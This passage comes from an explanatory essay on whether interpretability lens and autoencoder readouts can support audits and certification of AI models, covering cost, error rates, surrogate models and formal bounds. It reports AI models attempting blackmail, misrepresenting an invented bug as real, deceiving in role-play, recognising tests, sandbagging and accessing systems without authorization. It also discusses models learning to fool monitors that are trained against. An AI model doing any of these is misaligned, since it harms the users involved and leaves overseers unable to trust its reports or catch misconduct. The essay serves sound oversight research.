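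Monitoring written reasoning might also have been enough. OpenAI said its existing monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor was not running.

On December 3, 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work. Its priorities now include detecting misaligned behavior that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. Lindsey cites both of Anthropic's incident assessments as examples of the team's recent work and notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

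The update also explains why tools that read a model's vectors are urgently needed. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without written reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These are good reasons to want such tools, but they don't show that the current ones are ready. Lindsey writes of the need to improve and evaluate such monitoring as well as deploy it.

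### The cost of looking

A lens takes little enough compute to run on every token a model processes. Suppose an auditor wants to track the 28 tokens from the blackmail test in a model whose vectors have 5,000 entries. Apart from normalization, each tracked token's score is one dot product, so a layer requires 140,000 multiplications, and 35 layers require about 5 million. A model with 27 billion parameters already does roughly 27 billion multiplications to process each token, so the lens would add about 0.02%.

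NLAs take far more compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the main training stage took Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. An auditor may not need to repeat this for every version of a model, because the team's NLAs also seemed to work on related versions, though the team did not study this carefully.

Most of the compute goes into using an NLA, which writes about 500 tokens for every vector. Describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens, and the team considers longer transcripts impractical to decode in full. Sampling 50 positions reduces this to 25,000 tokens per transcript, but the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed for Anthropic would still require 230 billion tokens.

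Given these costs, it makes more sense to monitor everything with a lens and use an NLA to examine the few places that look suspicious. Sampling saves money but reduces coverage, as in the blackmail test.

Auditors also have to work out what the flagged words mean. In the Opus 4.6 audit, they did this by rewriting prompts, tracing features and searching the training data. Developers might be tempted to avoid this work by training the model until the alarming readouts disappear. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking readouts would encourage it to satisfy whoever reads them, much as penalizing bad written reasoning did in Baker and colleagues' work.

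## Whether readouts could support certification

A certificate is a statement about a model that others can rely on, with a stated scope (the model version, kinds of flaw and uses it covers) and a stated error rate (how often the procedure behind it gives the wrong answer). A bad lead from a lens wastes some of an auditor's time, but a mistaken certificate does more damage because other people act on it without repeating the work.

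### Finding something and finding nothing

One well-confirmed case can support a statement of the form "we found X". For example, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail after they ablated test-related words. That finding would still hold if the lens had missed many other things.

To certify that X is absent from a model's computation, the lens must be able to show X wherever the model might be using it. The lens did not meet this requirement in the line-length experiment, where the model used a number that never appeared in the readout.

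In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues argue that if a model's strategic deliberation passes through the J-space, reading the J-space where the model makes decisions will reveal it. They recommend the lens for flagging transcripts at scale, but don't claim that it is sufficient for monitoring or that every sophisticated plan must appear in the J-space. Well-practiced misbehavior might bypass the J-space, and a plan's key concept may have no single-token name. For example, "sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance on a test, might appear only as "sand", which few auditors would flag.

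An auditor would have to test the lens on models known to exhibit each kind of misconduct to find out for which kinds the condition holds.

### What fifty successes prove

Suppose an auditor applies a lens to 50 independent model organisms, each trained to have a flaw, and the lens detects the flaw in all 50. The miss rate could still be well above zero. If the lens misses a fraction p of such models, the chance of no misses in 50 is (1 − p)^50. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

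(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 6%. Getting the limit below 1% would take 299 model organisms without a miss, and below 0.1% almost 3,000. A single miss among the 50 would raise the limit to about 9%.

This calculation depends on the 50 models being independent. If they were ten copies each of five training recipes, and the copies always succeeded or failed together, the auditor would have only five independent results. Five successes out of five would leave a miss rate as high as 45% possible.

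The limit also applies only to flaws like those tested. Researchers can plant flaws such as a secret word or a tendency to add chocolate to recipes, but a flaw that arises by accident in training may have a different internal form. However many planted flaws are tested, the results give no statistical limit for flaws unlike them.

A lens that flagged every model would also pass this test. The auditor therefore needs to run the lens on comparable models without the flaw and report how many it flags.

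### Ten bad transcripts in a million

False alarms matter even more when an auditor searches for rare events. Suppose 10 out of a million transcripts contain serious misconduct, and a lens flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest.

| | Bad transcripts | Other transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 990,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 110,000.

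The lens can still be a useful first filter, because reviewing 10,000 transcripts is much easier than reviewing a million. If a second check has the same rates and makes its errors independently of the lens, about 108 transcripts remain flagged, and about 8 of them are bad. But the two checks together catch only 81% of the bad transcripts.

The same lens is a poor basis for concluding that the million transcripts contain no misconduct. If its misses are independent, it has a 35% chance (0.9^10) of catching all ten bad transcripts. Adding the second check lowers this to 12%. An unflagged transcript is very likely to be harmless, but nearly all the transcripts were harmless to begin with.

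Anthropic's search for unauthorized access to real systems was similar, although it used text rather than readouts. It found four incidents among 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Most of those flags were not errors, because the first stage checked only for signs of internet access.

Anthropic already knew of the four incidents when it began this wider search, so they served as a test of it. The search found all four, which by the calculation above is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. Those four cases alone can't establish that the search would have caught nearly all such incidents, but it is good evidence that they were rare.

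### Fixing the procedure in advance

These calculations assume a single procedure with one miss rate and one false-alarm rate. An auditor who looks through readouts until something seems suspicious doesn't have such a procedure. To issue a certificate, the auditor would have to choose the lens, layers, token positions, words and threshold before seeing the test cases. In Donnelly and colleagues' study, J-lens readouts ranged from the best detector tested to little better than guessing, which shows how much these choices can matter.

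The results also have to be repeatable. Two lenses fitted on different texts can return different tokens for the same vector, so the certificate should identify the lens matrix and report how often refitting it changes the verdict. If people judge the word lists, several should judge the same lists without knowing which models have the flaw, and the error rate should include how often they disagree.

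Validation has to use the exact model version that the certificate covers. Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens can keep predicting well after fine-tuning, but an alarm threshold might not transfer even when the lens does. Gurnee and colleagues showed that a modest amount of training can change what a lens returns. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. When they then tested it on tasks without any interruption, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "transparent" had become more prominent in the readouts while the model was still reading the prompt.

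In this case the behavior changed too. In one test, the model received 27 transcripts in which an agent had planted a software bug after failing to find one, and was asked for a progress summary. Training reduced the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Ablating the directions of 176 related words raised the score back to 0.22 but did not change the original model's score of 0.25. So the new content accounted for most of the improvement.

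The link was weaker on a second test, which used 100 role-playing scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablating 63 related words raised it only to 0.23. The same ablation also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48. An auditor therefore could not assume that the appearance of "honestly" is as good a sign of honest behavior in the second test as in the first.

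If developers train a model against the readout, directly or indirectly, the decoded words may change while the misconduct remains. The auditor would therefore have to show that the lens still detects known flaws after that training.

Reading a vector requires access to the model's internal states, and fitting a J-lens also requires backward passes through its weights. An outside auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model can do neither.

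### Testing an open model in place of a closed one

A possible workaround is to study an open model that gives similar answers and assume that the closed model works the same way. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured how far this assumption holds. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, mainly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

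Chlenski and colleagues' basic measurement is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If a model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, the log-odds are ln(4), or 1.39. They removed one sentence from the prompt and measured the change. If the model now gives each answer 50%, the log-odds are 0, so that sentence contributed 1.39. Some companies report enough probabilities to calculate log-odds without access to the model's vectors.

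Prediction fidelity here means agreement on the log-odds, and attribution fidelity means agreement on the sentences' contributions. Both are measured by r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. Between open and closed models, the median was 0.669 for predictions and 0.404 for attributions. Models that gave the same answer thus often differed in which sentences supported it.

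Part of the gap arises because models can easily agree on the answer. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions, but only 0.42 and 0.35 within the two groups of questions with the same correct answer. Much of the overall figure reflected both models separating the "yes" questions from the "no" questions. When both models in a pair answered correctly, the gap could reverse. The low attribution figures therefore matter more than the gap.

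These results bear on lenses because the log-odds are the difference between two token scores in the last layer's readout. If removing a sentence changes this difference in one model but not in another, the two models' final readouts respond differently to the same evidence. In the open models, Chlenski and colleagues also measured how removing a sentence changed the final vectors. The size of the change agreed well between models (a median r² of 0.843). But a lens depends on the direction of the change, and the extent to which it pointed toward "yes" or "no" agreed poorly (0.201).

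Attention patterns matched closely across the open models, with a median of 0.904 by one measure, but explained less than 1% of the variation in the sentences' contributions. Two models can therefore look alike on an internal measure that has little to do with what determines their answers.

The best attribution fidelity was 0.826, between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. A closely related model may therefore be a reasonable substitute for some purposes, but an auditor of a closed model rarely has one. Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families because users cannot get token probabilities from them. Auditors can use an open model to get ideas about what to look for in a closed one, but certifying the closed model would require testing it directly.

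### Proving bounds on an interpretation

Sampling can't rule out rare inputs on which an interpretation fails. Formal verification tries to rule them out by proving a limit that holds for every input in a defined set. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to sparse autoencoders and to transcoders, which use a small number of learned features to imitate a multilayer perceptron. In both cases, people read the labels of the active features as an account of the model's computation.

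Ladner and Althoff use an example to show why a guarantee would be useful. A sentence about cultivating a pathogen activates features related to pathogens. Replacing a word with a synonym changes the main features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

They measured this by comparing the 20 most active features before and after a change to the input text. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, the overlap they found corresponds to roughly 11 of the 20 features remaining in the top 20 after one word was replaced, and roughly 5 after the sentence was reworded. For an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the figures were about 17 and 14. These are the worst cases their search found, averaged over layers, so worse ones may exist.

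To obtain a guarantee, they define a region of vectors meant to contain the effects of all the synonym replacements. A verifier, a program that calculates guaranteed bounds, then tries to prove that everywhere in the region, each entry of the replacement network's output is within δ of the model's. A search for large differences gives a lower bound on the smallest δ for which this holds, and the proof gives an upper bound.

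For the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 1, the proven δ was below 1. That is not especially tight, because the altered sentences moved the model's own vectors by about as much. The proven δ was larger at later layers. The search for bad cases also found larger errors there, so the verifier's imprecision doesn't explain the trend.

Retraining the layer-6 autoencoder to make it easier to verify lowered the proven bound by about 90%. Even then, only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features could be proven to survive. The paper attributes this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token in 21% of cases when one word was replaced. Stability by itself is the wrong goal, because an interpretation of a fragile model should change when the computation changes, and a useless tool that always returned the same harmless features would be perfectly stable.

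The verifiers don't yet scale to a whole language model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a separate region at each layer from the vectors that altered sentences produce there, without carrying the full set of inputs through the earlier layers. Their guarantees hold for the vectors in each region but don't cover every paraphrase.

A lens would be easier to bound in one respect. Apart from normalization, it scores each token with a dot product, so a token's highest and lowest scores over a region with flat sides occur at the corners. One could prove that "deceive" never enters the top ten anywhere in such a region, but this would only be a proof about the lens. A verifier can't prove that the lens leaves out nothing important, because nobody has precisely specified which words a correct readout should contain. A sparse autoencoder does have a target, since it should rebuild the vector.

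### What regulators and reviewers ask for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. It doesn't prescribe a way to read a model's vectors. The accompanying code of practice, as published in July 2025, gives examples of evaluation methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior) and model organisms. The list doesn't mention lens readouts, but it isn't exhaustive, so a developer could submit them.

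Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. This certification covers an organization's processes, such as how it assigns responsibility and handles risk, but not what a particular model computes.

The closest existing thing to a claim that a model lacks a dangerous flaw may be a developer's own risk assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes the claim that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". "Pervasive" sets this apart from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which the report treats separately. Four arguments support the claim:

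- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the training that these particular models received
- the results of an alignment assessment

Lens readouts would fit best in the alignment assessment, where the audit of Opus 4.6 used them. They would then support one of four arguments for a claim worded as a probability, which requires much less of them than certifying a model on their own. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognize tests more often than it believes. Better readouts could help with that problem, but current ones can miss such recognition, as the blackmail evaluation showed.

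In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement therefore did not depend on anyone having read the models' vectors and found no sign of misalignment. The argument from limited capabilities will weaken as models become more capable.

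An earlier review also relied on evidence from outside the model. In March, METR (2026) judged that several subclaims in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk were weak, but it agreed with the overall conclusion, partly because the model had already been in use for weeks without major incidents.

The terms of such reviews also affect how far others can rely on them. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which addressed a different question. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose this, but readers can't check the reasoning.

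A certificate based on a lens would face the same conflict, because the transcripts and word lists could reveal confidential work. As a compromise, the reviewer could publish the procedure's miss and false-alarm rates on model organisms while keeping the transcripts private.

### Readouts as supporting evidence

The case for admitting readouts is that they may be informative where other evidence is weak, such as when a model answers without written reasoning. They don't have to be conclusive to be useful. Suppose that other tests leave a 10% chance that a model has a certain flaw, and that a lens procedure flags 60% of models with the flaw and 5% of models without it. If it doesn't flag this model, the probability of the flaw becomes

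(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.045

The clean readout has cut the estimated risk by more than half. A reviewer should take that into account, provided the lens detects something the other tests don't.

But if the procedure flags only 5% of models with this flaw, the same as its false-alarm rate, the probability stays at 10%. The argument for admitting a clean readout therefore depends on the detection rate, which researchers can measure only for flaws they know how to create and would have to guess for flaws nobody has reproduced.

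The other objection is that people may misinterpret the evidence. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of other interpretability tools in which machine-learning practitioners trusted the outputs too much and applied them beyond what the methods support. Lincroft and colleagues also ran a workshop on the logit lens with 13 philosophy graduate students who had no background in machine learning research. Of the ten who completed the exercise, nine found something potentially interesting in their own prompts, but the students struggled to design experiments that would support a general conclusion. Several spontaneously asked for a way to test whether the model used what the lens showed.

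The students were a small group of beginners, and professional auditors should do better. But the people who rely on a certificate may know less about lenses than the students did after the workshop. They could find a list containing "honest" and "safe" more persuasive than an error rate, even if the list had almost no value as evidence.

On balance, reviewers should admit readouts when the auditor reports the detection and false-alarm rates for the flaw in question. They should not let a clean readout replace a behavioral test unless someone has shown that it catches what that test would have caught. With invented numbers, a defensible sentence in an audit might read:

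In 14 of 500 test runs of version 2.3, the model replaced a tool's result without telling the user. A lens procedure fixed in advance flagged 11 of those 14 runs and 6 of the other 486. Repeating all 500 runs with the flagged directions ablated reduced the silent replacements to 3.

The sentence identifies the version and the behavior, gives the lens's false positives and false negatives, and includes an intervention. Readers can rely on the counts even if they disagree about what the words in the readout meant.

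An indefensible sentence would be:

> The lens showed no signs of deception, so version 2.3 is not deceptive.

The claim that version 2.3 is not deceptive because the lens showed no deception has no error rate, covers every kind of deception in every setting, and assumes that the lens would have shown any deception present. The auditor could instead report that the procedure did not flag version 2.3, and that it had missed 4 of 50 models trained to conceal tool errors. The miss rate for such models could then be as high as 17% at 95% confidence.
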